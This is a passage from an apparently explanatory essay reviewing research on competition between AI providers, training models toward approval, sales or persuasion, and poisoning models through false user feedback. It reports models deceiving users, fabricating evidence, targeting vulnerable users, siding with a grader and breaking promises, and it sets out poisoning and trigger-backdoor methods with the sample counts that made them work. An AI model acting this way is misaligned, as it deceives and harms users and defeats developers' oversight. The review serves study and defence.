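Relying on users' original tastes would also be a mistake, because people learn. Someone who disliked blunt criticism might come to value it after seeing it improve several letters. The second equation describes this change and the flattery case in the same way. Genuine preference, as defined here, depends on whether users would approve of the change if they understood it, and the equation has no term for this.

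The job applicant's case is easier to judge because the applicant still wants the letter to lead to an interview, even after developing a taste for praise. If flattering letters lead to fewer interviews, the assistant is misaligned even if its users enjoy them. Users who ask for pictures of airplanes and cats may have no aim beyond the taste itself, so it is much less clear what the model has done wrong. In either case, a developer would need evidence other than current ratings, such as outcomes or the judgments of people who haven't been using the model.

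### How more or better models can leave users worse off

Competition might limit this misalignment, since users who dislike one company's model can switch to another's. In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) study a market in which platforms choose which model to offer and users go to the platform that suits them best. Each platform wants to serve as many users as possible and to serve them well. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no platform can gain if it alone changes its choice.

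In one of their examples there are two platforms and two equally large groups of users, who score the available models as follows.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Group B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Before model 3 exists, one platform offers model 1 to group A and the other offers model 2 to group B, and the average user gets 0.85. When model 3 arrives, both platforms adopt it and split the users evenly, and the average falls to 0.84. Group A gains 0.01 and group B loses 0.03, although no model has become worse. Either platform could return to model 2, but it would then attract only group B and get 0.40, instead of the 0.42 it gets from half of all users.

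Wei, Shi and Zhang also simulated a market with five image generators and six groups of users. Going from one platform to six raised users' average score, but never to the best possible level. Adding generators made the market more varied only when they differed enough from the existing ones. Adding close substitutes for the leader made it more uniform. They then trained new models to win users. One training method raised average welfare, and another lowered it.

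*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) shows that accuracy can have a similar effect, using an example in which three providers answer a yes-or-no question. The right answer is "yes" for 60% of users and "no" for the other 40%, and at first the providers can't tell them apart. Two providers answer "yes" to everybody and the third answers "no". Users can move to whichever provider is right for them, so nobody gets a wrong answer, whereas a single provider would have been wrong for 40%.

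Suppose all three providers get better data, which divides users into two equal groups. In one group 40% need "yes", and in the other 80% do. A single provider's error rate would fall from 40% to 30%. With three competing providers, those in the first group still give different answers, so everyone finds a correct one. In the second group, all three answer "yes", because each then gets a third of the whole group, whereas switching to "no" would win only the 20% who need it. No provider gives that 20% a correct answer. They are a tenth of all users, so the error rate across the market rises from zero to 10%.

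In general, a minority goes unserved on yes-or-no questions when its share is below 1/m, where m is the number of equally well-known providers. Six providers would be enough to serve the 20% in this example. Jagadeesan and colleagues found similar reversals in simulations on CIFAR-10. With three providers, for instance, users were better off when all of them built on the image-recognition network VGG16 than when all of them built on AlexNet, although a single provider would have made fewer errors with AlexNet.

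### When rivalry corrects the providers' faults

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a more hopeful result. In its example, a doctor consults AI models made by drug companies. Every model favours treatments that help the patient, but also favours its own company's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel out when averaged, leaving the doctor's own aim.

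More generally, they assume that some weighted combination of the providers' goals matches the user's goal to within an error ε. No single provider has to be well aligned. In one version of their model, the user examines every provider and then deals only with the best. They prove that in any Nash equilibrium the user gets at least

$$U_{\text{aligned}} - 2\varepsilon$$

where U<sub>aligned</sub> is what a perfectly aligned provider would deliver.

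Take ε to be zero, and suppose the user is getting less than a perfectly aligned provider would deliver. Any provider could win the user by offering the aligned model, so if none does, each must like the present outcome at least as much as the aligned one. But the user's goal is a weighted combination of the providers' goals, so the user must also like the present outcome at least as much, which contradicts the assumption.

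Collina and colleagues tested whether such combinations exist. They gave a language model 100 differently worded instructions and compared the resulting film ratings with average human ratings. The best weighted combination of the 100 sets of ratings had 71% to 75% less squared error than the best single set. For judgments about ethical scenarios the reduction was about 52%, but another prompt to the same model was used in place of the human. A plain average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single set. These are average errors, whereas the theorem's ε is the largest error over the outcomes that matter, so the theorem's guarantee could be much weaker than these percentages suggest. In small simulated markets with up to six providers, users usually gained a good deal when a second provider joined the first.

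The result depends on the providers having different faults. In the cover letter example, honest criticism is worth 10 to the applicant and praise is worth 8. If every provider shares the applicant's goal but adds 3 for praise, perhaps because all of them learned from similar thumbs-up data, then each values praise at 11 and honest criticism at 10. None wants to offer honest criticism, even to win the applicant, and no weighted combination of their goals removes the shared bias. The applicant gets 8, even though they can judge letters perfectly and switch providers freely.

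Providers in this model care about what the user ends up doing, even when the user has chosen a rival. This assumption fits a drug company that wants to sell its drug. A company that mainly wants customers would instead offer the honest assistant and win the applicant from its rivals, provided the applicant could recognise the better letter.

### What competition requires of users and providers

The hopeful and pessimistic results rest on similar assumptions about users. In the examples from Jagadeesan and colleagues and from Wei, Shi and Zhang, people find the provider that is right for them. In Collina and colleagues' theorem, the user evaluates every provider and then uses the chosen one perfectly. The results differ mainly because of their assumptions about providers. Collina and colleagues begin with a fixed set of providers whose faults offset one another. In the other two papers, providers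 choose what to offer in order to win users, and may all choose the same thing.

Collina and colleagues model one user, or many who want the same thing, so their model has no minority to neglect. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends this approach to users who want different things. If providers can tailor their behaviour to each person, and the providers' goals still combine suitably, every user does almost as well as with an aligned provider that has only the information all providers share. If providers must treat everyone alike, the guarantee needs further conditions. Personalization also helps in the market example, where a platform could raise the average to 0.855 by giving model 3 to group A and model 2 to group B.

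The outcome can be much worse if users misjudge quality. Wei, Shi and Zhang allow for random mistakes and find that they widen the gap between what platforms want and what serves users. Consistent mistakes are a bigger problem because they can make competition reward the worse assistant across the whole market. If the applicant experiences praise as worth 11 and honesty as worth 10, a company competing for customers will offer praise, and one that offers honesty will lose customers.

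None of these papers includes a real barrier to switching providers. Jagadeesan and colleagues let some providers be better known, but reputation affects a user's choice only when providers serve that user equally well. Unequal reputations can even help minorities. With two equally known providers and a 30% minority, both serve the majority, so 30% of users get a wrong answer. If one provider has 80% of the reputation, the lesser-known one has more to gain from serving the minority, and the error rate falls to about 14%.

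A true switching cost would protect the current provider. Suppose two models start out equal, the switching cost is 2 points, and the current model loses half a point with each update while the rival stays the same. The user has no reason to leave until the fifth update, but would leave at once after a sudden drop of 3 points. On this reasoning, a provider facing competition loses users sooner after a sudden failure than through gradual misalignment, even when users notice every step.

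Changing tastes would add to that protection. In the example where users grow used to flattery, an honest rival would have a slight advantage at the start. After the second round of retraining, users who compared the two assistants would sincerely prefer the flattering one and stay with it.

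## Experiments that train AI models to win sales, votes and approval

The argument that competition can reward flattery rests on mathematical models, but other researchers have trained real language models to win over an audience and checked what else changed. In these experiments, the developer chooses a target, such as sales or thumbs-up ratings, and any damage is a side effect of training towards it.

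### Three simulated markets

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, El and Zou gave two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three writing tasks. The models turned an Amazon description of an electronic product into a sales pitch, a congressional candidate's biography into a short campaign speech, and a news article into a social media post meant to get likes. El and Zou always instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

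Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of twenty characters. Each had a short biography, and some came from films, such as Dorothy from Kansas, who loves her dog Toto. Each character read two versions of a message, wrote some thoughts about them and picked one.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two versions and learns to imitate the one that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. This is one round of the retraining loop described earlier. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two versions. Each task had 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

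GPT-4o, a larger model, then checked every test message for one or two kinds of harmful content. The table shows how often each trained model's messages beat those of its untrained version, and the share of messages GPT-4o flagged.

| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
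| Sales: choices won | 50% | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections: choices won | 50% | 52.4% | 53.0% | 50% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Social media: choices won | 50% | 55.4% | 57.5% | 50% | 52.8% | 52.4% |
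| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

El and Zou summarise these results by pairing each gain with the harms that accompanied it. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. A 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The gains are percentage points above an even split, while the harms are relative increases.

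Only the social media figures describe a single trained model. The sales figures combine Llama's gain under one training method with its increase in deception under the other. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's 6.3-point gain came with 5.7% more misrepresentation. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Llama's own 4.9-point gain came with 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist language. Comparing gains and harms within the same trained model changes the size of the harms, but they still rise alongside success.

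Many of the changes are subtle. The product description for a Garmin watch case did not include its material, and neither did the untrained model's sales pitch. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch included the phrase "high-quality materials", and after training on text feedback, it described the case as silicone. In another example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, but the post written by the model trained on text feedback gave the death toll as 80.

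### Large percentages of small numbers

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is weak evidence on its own. It is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or from about 23 to 27 in 1,024. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times and averaged the results. In two of the three runs, the trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54%. The average rose mainly because the untrained model's rate was only 1.76% in the other run.

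The social media figure is much more reliable. The share of Qwen's posts with invented numbers rose by 188.6%, from about 17 to 49 in 1,024, and the three runs barely differed. But Llama's rate fell by 28.9% under text feedback while its posts became more popular, so gaining popularity did not require more invention. Even after these changes, Llama's posts contained invented numbers more often than Qwen's.

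Qwen's sales results don't fit the idea of a bargain either, in which a model gains sales by becoming less honest. Rejection fine-tuning raised its misrepresentation by 57.1%, the largest relative increase in the sales task, but its pitches won only 50.1% of choices, so it sold almost nothing extra.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with a second audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. All the trained models again won more choices. The trained model had a higher harm rate than the untrained one in 18 of 20 comparisons with the first audience, but in only 13 with the second. Populism and misrepresentation still rose in every case, while election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The evidence on sales is also better with the second audience. Training with text feedback raised Llama's misrepresentation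 rate from 2.4% to 3.6%, and every run of the trained model had a higher rate than every run of the untrained one.

The checks are crude. The disinformation check counted any number that was not in the source, so it would flag a correct figure from elsewhere and miss an invented quotation. The sales check looked for pitches that recommended or excused deceptive conduct, which is an indirect test of whether the pitch itself was deceptive. El and Zou labelled 20 examples per check by hand, and GPT-4o's labels matched theirs on 18 examples for four checks and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. Only ten of the examples for each check were harmless, so they could easily have missed a false-alarm rate of a few percent, which is larger than most of the changes in the table.

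### Finding the users who reward harm

A chatbot often knows more about its user than a seller knows about a crowd. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what training on approval does in that situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers trained it to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, then collected ratings on the new version. Their main model, Llama-3-8B, is now old and weak, but the experiment remains one of the closest to how deployed chatbots are updated.

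They built four settings in which a harmful reply could earn a good rating:

- In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as gambling or drugs and rewarded encouragement.
- In the booking setting, the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and users disliked hearing about the error.
- In the advice setting, users wondered whether to try something harmful and rated the conversation well if they tried it and had a good time.
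- In the politics setting, users rewarded agreement with their views.

The model had gone through safety training and at first behaved acceptably in most cases. Within a few rounds it was encouraging addictions, falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and agreeing with extreme political opinions.

At first, every simulated user could be exploited in this way. That is unrealistic for therapy, since many people value hearing a hard truth, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. A profile supplied with each conversation suggested that the user was either gullible and dependent on the chatbot or independent-minded. Only the gullible users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the profiles no longer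 indicated who was gullible.

This changes what the earlier mathematics implies about minorities. In the two-output example, output B disappears if fewer than a third of users favour it, because the model gives every user the same mix of outputs. But a chatbot that can tell users apart can give honest replies to 98% of people and harmful ones to the other 2%, and so win approval from both groups.

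An A/B test could show this as an improvement. Suppose the exploitable 2% of users give a thumbs-up to 20% of honest replies and 90% of harmful ones, and nobody else's ratings change. The overall approval rate then rises by 1.4 percentage points. Standard benchmarks may not reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues ran their models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity and often found no change, even when every user had been exploitable. With 2% exploitable, the therapy model scored the same as the original model.

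The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning before replying to therapy users. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this doesn't establish what the model was trying to do. But a developer who checks the reasoning for signs of bad intent could be reassured despite the harmful advice.

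### Persuading a juror

Later experiments make fabrication easier to measure. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses records of trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. Another plays a juror and gives the probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward depends almost entirely on how much that probability rises. Because the evidence is fixed, any claim the list doesn't support counts as a fabrication.

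The experiment puts a model under pressure similar to that in El and Zou's, though it is not a replication, and finds a much larger effect. The untrained Qwen3-4B raised a stubborn juror's probability from 10% to 59%. After 100 training steps, it raised it to 96%. Over the same period, its fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. The slightly larger Qwen3-8B followed the same pattern. At the end of training, Qwen3-4B fabricated something in nearly every trial with the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of trials with a juror who began undecided.

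The models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, although they had trained only on trials.

Across 8,800 trials, logical argument, misrepresentation and invented evidence were all associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The reward did not depend on whether a method was honest, so the training could strengthen whichever methods the model found first. This may help explain why El and Zou's two models moved in opposite directions on social media, though neither team tested that.

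Some of the fabrication was probably not deliberate. Wei, Desai and colleagues showed the models fabricated claims one at a time and asked whether each was true. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising that the same claims were false, even when they were not playing the prosecutor. A developer who asks a model whether it is making things up could therefore get a sincere "no" from one that fabricates constantly.

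### How the fixes fared

Telling models to be honest had little effect. El and Zou instructed their models throughout to stay faithful to their sources. Wei, Desai and colleagues gave the prosecutor a full list of acceptable and unacceptable strategies, which initially reduced its use of the unacceptable ones by 6% to 14%. Training some models first on examples of arguments without unacceptable strategies reduced that use further. Both benefits shrank as training for persuasion continued. In some cases the model identified a strategy as forbidden in its written reasoning, then used it in its next argument.

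Adding safety training didn't work well either. The therapy model remained harmful even when Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round of training, at up to three quarters of the data. But its benchmark scores improved, so a developer relying on them would have thought the fix had worked.

Filtering the training data was more useful. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. They tried four versions of this filter, and none worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would eventually discover a false booking, but they might never suspect that the model had asked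 about the weather to avoid making one.

The most effective fix was to change the reward. Wei, Desai and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each unacceptable strategy, so using one increased the reward only if it raised the juror's probability by more than 30 percentage points. The penalty reduced the number of these strategies by more than half, and worked better against coercion than against false or distorted claims. It also made the models much less persuasive. The shift in the juror's belief grew by 26% to 27% with the penalty, compared with 76% for the smaller model and more than 100% for the larger one without it. Combining the penalty with clean examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4 mini, gave the best balance.

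A company in a competitive market would have to accept that loss while its rivals might not. The measured benefit may also be overstated. The same model played the juror, identified the unacceptable strategies during training and counted them afterwards, so part of the improvement could come from learning to use strategies that this model fails to detect.

Teaching models to spot fabrications made them nearly perfect at recognising invented evidence, but they still used about as many unacceptable strategies as before.

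### Learning to please the grader

Training on a score might teach a model particular tricks, such as inventing evidence. It might also teach the model to work out what earns a high score and do that, regardless of what its users want. These outcomes are hard to tell apart while the score rewards what users want, because the model behaves well in either case.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain style of code and users preferred the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. If f is one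 of the two styles, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ (grader wants } f) - \text{rate of } f \text{ (users want } f)$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The team also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, which represented the developer, and between the grader and a fictional European law.

The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during one long training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and the law. They changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. But the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a pronounced rise on only two of the four main tests, and a smaller, partly uncertain one on the other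 two.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish its task. The last version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and leadership wanted honesty. When the preferences were reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For the earliest version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model had an incentive to falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result.

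The last version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents, so they didn't make it dishonest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. In the earliest version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because both drew attention to honesty.

This bears on user feedback only indirectly, because o3's graders mostly scored technical tasks and the tests involved short pieces of code. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings might learn to pursue approval in a similar way, but this experiment didn't test that. The evidence also comes from a single training run. If the finding generalises, it weakens tests of honesty in particular, because a model that believes it is being scored on honesty will be honest during the test but not necessarily afterwards.

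### Simulated audiences and missing rivals

Language models played the audience in all the experiments on persuasion and approval. El and Zou acknowledge that a simulated customer may like text that resembles its own writing, so they also showed real people 49 pairs of sales pitches. Each pair had one pitch by Llama after training with text feedback and one by the untrained model. The 38 people who passed the attention checks chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% for the simulated customers. The statistical test overstates the certainty because it treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them. The agreement between the two figures is still impressive.

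The experiment tests only half of the claim, though. Participants said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, but they never received a product, so they could not discover that a case advertised as silicone was made of something else.

Williams and colleagues did not test their models on real users, partly for ethical reasons. They argue that the simulation needs to be right about only a small minority, because the models learned to target vulnerable users even when these were only 2% of all users. They also cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgments led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. The sycophantic GPT-4o update makes it more plausible that ordinary ratings can have such effects outside the laboratory. Still, the advice setting depends on users having a good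 time after a harmful choice, and Williams and colleagues themselves call it unrealistic.

The objection that the models are too small is weaker than it was in 2024. Williams and colleagues saw the same effects in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights, and o3 was a leading model when OpenAI released it. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 leading models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Of the 2,583 emails the models sent one another, 12.6% were misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts at collusion. False claims were the most common. Models that performed better were no more honest. Models were also more likely to send a misaligned email when their stock was low or the other business had just sent one. But the researchers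 didn't train the models on their profits, so the study can't show that competition made them worse over time. The misaligned emails also went to rival businesses rather than the models' own users.

I think the most serious gap is that no one can expose a lie. In El and Zou's experiment, a pitch competed only with another draft by the same model during training, and with a pitch from the untrained version during testing. Neither competitor could tell the customer that the watch case was not silicone. The Old Bailey prosecutor also faced no defence lawyer.

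Lying can become unprofitable even if few customers discover it. Suppose a lie raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 56%, each sale earns $10, and each buyer who discovers the lie costs the company $20 in refunds and lost business. Lying would then lose money once more than about 5% of buyers found out. But this would discourage lying in training only if the developer's training target included those costs, and to include them the company would need to connect later refunds to the pitches that led to them. A model trained on sales alone would learn to lie even where lying lost money.

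### Build-up during training

El and Zou trained each model only once, so their results compare each model before and after training. The other experiments tracked the change during training. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, harmful behaviour grew more extreme over successive rounds, each with new user ratings. Fabrication in the Old Bailey trials rose over 100 training steps. Højmark and colleagues measured o3's coding style at four stages of training, but its honesty only at the first and last.

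The harm built up in steps, but mostly quickly and inside a laboratory. Nobody released the intermediate versions or checked whether each step was small enough to pass an A/B test. If a company released only the final version, users would experience all the harm at once, as a sudden failure, whereas they would experience it gradually if the company released every round, as Cursor nearly does with its five-hour updates.

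## Experiments that skew an AI model through false user feedback

In the experiments on sales, votes and approval, the developer chose the target that caused the damage. A rival with an ordinary account has much less control. It can write to the chatbot and rate the replies, but it can't write the replies or see what else goes into training. Several teams have tested how much false feedback can skew a language model, but most gave the attacker more power than an ordinary user has.

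### Planting a claim from an ordinary account

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test of a rival's position. The attacker could only send the model messages and rate its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model wrote every reply, so the attacker could reward a false claim only after the model had produced it. The team mainly used Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and checked the results on a Qwen model of the same size. Each main training set held 2,000 rated replies, of which 200 (10%) carried the attacker's false ratings. The rest came from a public dataset that stood in for honest users.

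One aim was to make the model treat the "wag", an invented African animal, as real. The team asked the model to choose between a false description of a wag and a statement that no such animal exists. It chose the false description 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded the messages. When the attacker had privileged access and could write false examples directly into the training data, the model chose the false description 97% of the time.

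A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the weaker of the two ordinary attacks left the model undecided about wags. The results were weaker still when the team asked about wags without offering two options. Attacks with privileged access produced false answers 93% of the time. Attacks with ordinary access produced almost none when the training set had up to 5,000 replies, even if 40% of the ratings were false. In a preliminary run with 10,000 replies and false ratings on half of them, the model gave false answers 16% of the time.

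The model learned to write insecure code more easily. The team rewarded programs that left out a standard security check when connecting to a financial website. After the usual 200 false ratings, the model left out the check in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can strengthen an existing habit more easily than it can teach a new fact. This is their most worrying result for a company that sells a coding assistant, because customers ask for code that makes such connections every day.

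The effect also depended heavily on the training method. These figures come from KTO, a method that learns from single ratings such as a thumbs-up. The team repeated the wag experiment with DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of replies, and found an effect of 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. This is far below 51%, although the team calls it comparable to the KTO result.

### Why an unchanged test score is little comfort

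Hillel and colleagues also gave their models TinyMMLU, a 100-question version of a general knowledge exam. In the privileged-access experiment, the score fell from 63.2% to 62.9%, a drop of less than one question. After the ordinary attacks, it stayed around 60%.

Developers use tests like this to decide whether to release an update. The exam has no questions about wags, so it can't detect a change in what the model writes about them, and a longer exam of the same kind wouldn't help. The insecure programs also did what the user had asked for, so they would pass a test of whether the code runs. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports a similar pattern when an attacker corrupts example tasks instead of ratings. Across models with 2 to 32 billion weights, the attacker's content appeared in unrelated tasks only 0.47% of the time on average.

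An A/B test might not do much better. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 touches on the planted claim, and each of those users gives a thumbs-down instead of a thumbs-up. The approval rate falls by 0.01 percentage points, which a developer would put down to chance.

But the same arithmetic limits the commercial damage. Few customers will leave over a fault that shows up in one conversation in 10,000, unless it is as serious as a security hole. To win a large share of a rival's users, a saboteur would normally have to make the rival's model worse at something many people use it for, and that appears to take far more false feedback.

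### Narrow changes and broad ones

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared narrow and broad attacks on three models with about seven billion weights each in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* They started with 42,537 pairs of replies in which people had marked the less harmful reply, and reversed some of those choices. In the narrow attack, they also added a fixed phrase, called a trigger, to the affected questions so that the model would learn to behave badly when the phrase appeared.

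With a trigger, reversing 0.5% of the pairs, or about 212, was enough to have a clear effect. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of one model's replies at 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 when the team had chosen the 212 pairs carefully, compared with 2.3 when it had chosen them at random. Without a trigger, the team reversed 25% to 50% of the pairs, and even carefully chosen reversals had less effect than random ones with a trigger.

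A rival would struggle to repeat the 212-pair result. The researchers picked the most influential pairs by examining a copy of the model trained on clean data, which a rival wouldn't have. A rival could examine its own model instead, but the most influential pairs differed from model to model. Of the three models, two shared only 22% of these pairs, and the third shared almost none with either.

A secret trigger phrase is also an odd choice for sabotage, because a competitor's customers have no reason to type it. An attacker could use a common topic as the trigger instead. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attempt to make models volunteer negative opinions whenever a user mentioned AI. When 10% of the preference pairs were false, the attack succeeded 30% of the time on one model and 7% on another. Training had taught the models to rank the false choices higher,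 but it only partly changed what they wrote. Hillel and colleagues found a similar gap in their models between choosing a false statement and producing one.

### Whether honest users dilute the attack

A few hundred false ratings are a small share of the feedback a popular chatbot collects. They could still skew the model if the effect depends on the number of false examples rather than their share of the total.

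Much of the evidence suggests that the number of bad examples matters more than their share of the training data. In Hillel and colleagues' tests with invented financial news, training on 100 false examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models from scratch on text that included a few corrupted documents. About 250 of these were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, whether it had 600 million weights or 13 billion, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A hundred were too few at any size tested. The number also mattered more than the share when the team fine-tuned finished models, or trained them further on a smaller dataset. *The Privacy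 Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for an attack that extracts private training data, in which 100 bad examples worked about as well among 10,000 as among 2,500.

Clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on those lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of messages that mentioned Michael and to no others. The extra lists probably helped the copy learn to associate German with the name instead of with writing numbers. Adding unrelated data weakened the effect, and removing the name from the 5,000 lists eliminated it. Clarke and colleagues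 trained their models to imitate examples, so nobody yet knows whether honest thumbs-up ratings could help a saboteur in the same way.

These findings seem to contradict the mathematics of malicious curation, in which the malicious share determines the outcome. The results probably differ because honest users don't always contradict the false ones. In the two-output example, every honest choice of A counts against B, but in the experiments honest users never mention wags, so their ratings don't counter the false claim. Hillel and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary feedback can't cancel the attacker's because it is mostly unrelated to the attacker's aim.

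If that is right, a few hundred ratings might plant an obscure claim in a very large dataset, but they wouldn't make a chatbot worse at writing cover letters, because thousands of honest applicants rate cover letters too. Pathmanathan and colleagues' results fit this account, since honest judgments about the same kind of harm contradicted each reversed pair that had no trigger. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also cites a proof that an attacker who adds false preferences may need a large number of them. None of these experiments tested the account directly by holding the false ratings fixed and adding honest ratings on the same subject, without any trigger to tell them apart.

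### Telling false users from unusual ones

A developer could try to remove false feedback before training. Online shops have dealt with false feedback for years, because sellers create fake customers to promote their products. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent kind of recommender that generates suggestions much as a language model generates text. The researchers added invented shopping histories in which customers looked at a popular product and then at the one the attacker wanted to promote.

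Adding 0.5% invented histories to a dataset of industrial products from Amazon made the promoted product 36.7 percentage points more likely to appear in the top ten suggestions after the popular product. Suggestions in other situations stayed about as good as before on two of the three datasets and got slightly worse on the third. The effect depended on linking the two products. In an earlier trial with 1% invented histories, placing the popular product just before the promoted one raised the promoted product's appearances by 43.3 points, compared with 0.1 points when the promoted product was added to random histories.

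The researchers then ran a standard fraud detector from 2015, set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine users. It caught between 0.0% and 1.2% of the invented users, so flagging 1% of users at random would have worked about as well. A real shop could also check payment details and devices, which are harder to fake than a browsing history. The experiment is still a warning for chatbot developers, who often know less about their users than a shop does.

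Ratings of chatbot replies are harder to check than a purchase. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that people differ in what they like and that no comparison between two replies has a true answer, so a developer can't check ratings against an answer key. The developer can only look for raters who disagree with everyone else.

Suppose 100,000 people rate cover letters, and 5,000 of them sincerely prefer blunt criticism. A rival hires 200 accounts to reward needlessly harsh letters. A filter that removes everyone who usually picks the harsher letter would catch all 200, but 96% of the accounts it removed would belong to honest users. The developer would also lose its evidence that some applicants want bluntness. A looser filter would spare more of these users, but the hired accounts could then avoid removal by making milder choices, as Wei and Zhang's attacker is designed to do.

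Even without a filter, developers already lose minority tastes when they combine ratings. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that pooled ratings reward a model as much for a decisive choice when raters were split as when they agreed. Unusual ratings also don't always express a taste. Some people asked to compare two replies have no real preference, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues. A filter based only on disagreement can't distinguish them from saboteurs or members of a minority.

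Filtering by disagreement doesn't always improve the data, even when nobody is attacking it. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) tested a filter that drops the comparisons a model is least confident about. The filter helped against two kinds of noise but not against random errors, because the share of wrong answers stayed the same no matter how much data it removed. Strict filtering also made the trained model worse by discarding too much useful data.

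A safer approach is to look for signs of fraud unrelated to users' tastes. A developer can require a login, check for bots, limit each account's influence and examine the conversations behind the ratings. Few sincere users would write anything like the attacker's contrived messages in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, although the team didn't test whether a filter could detect them.

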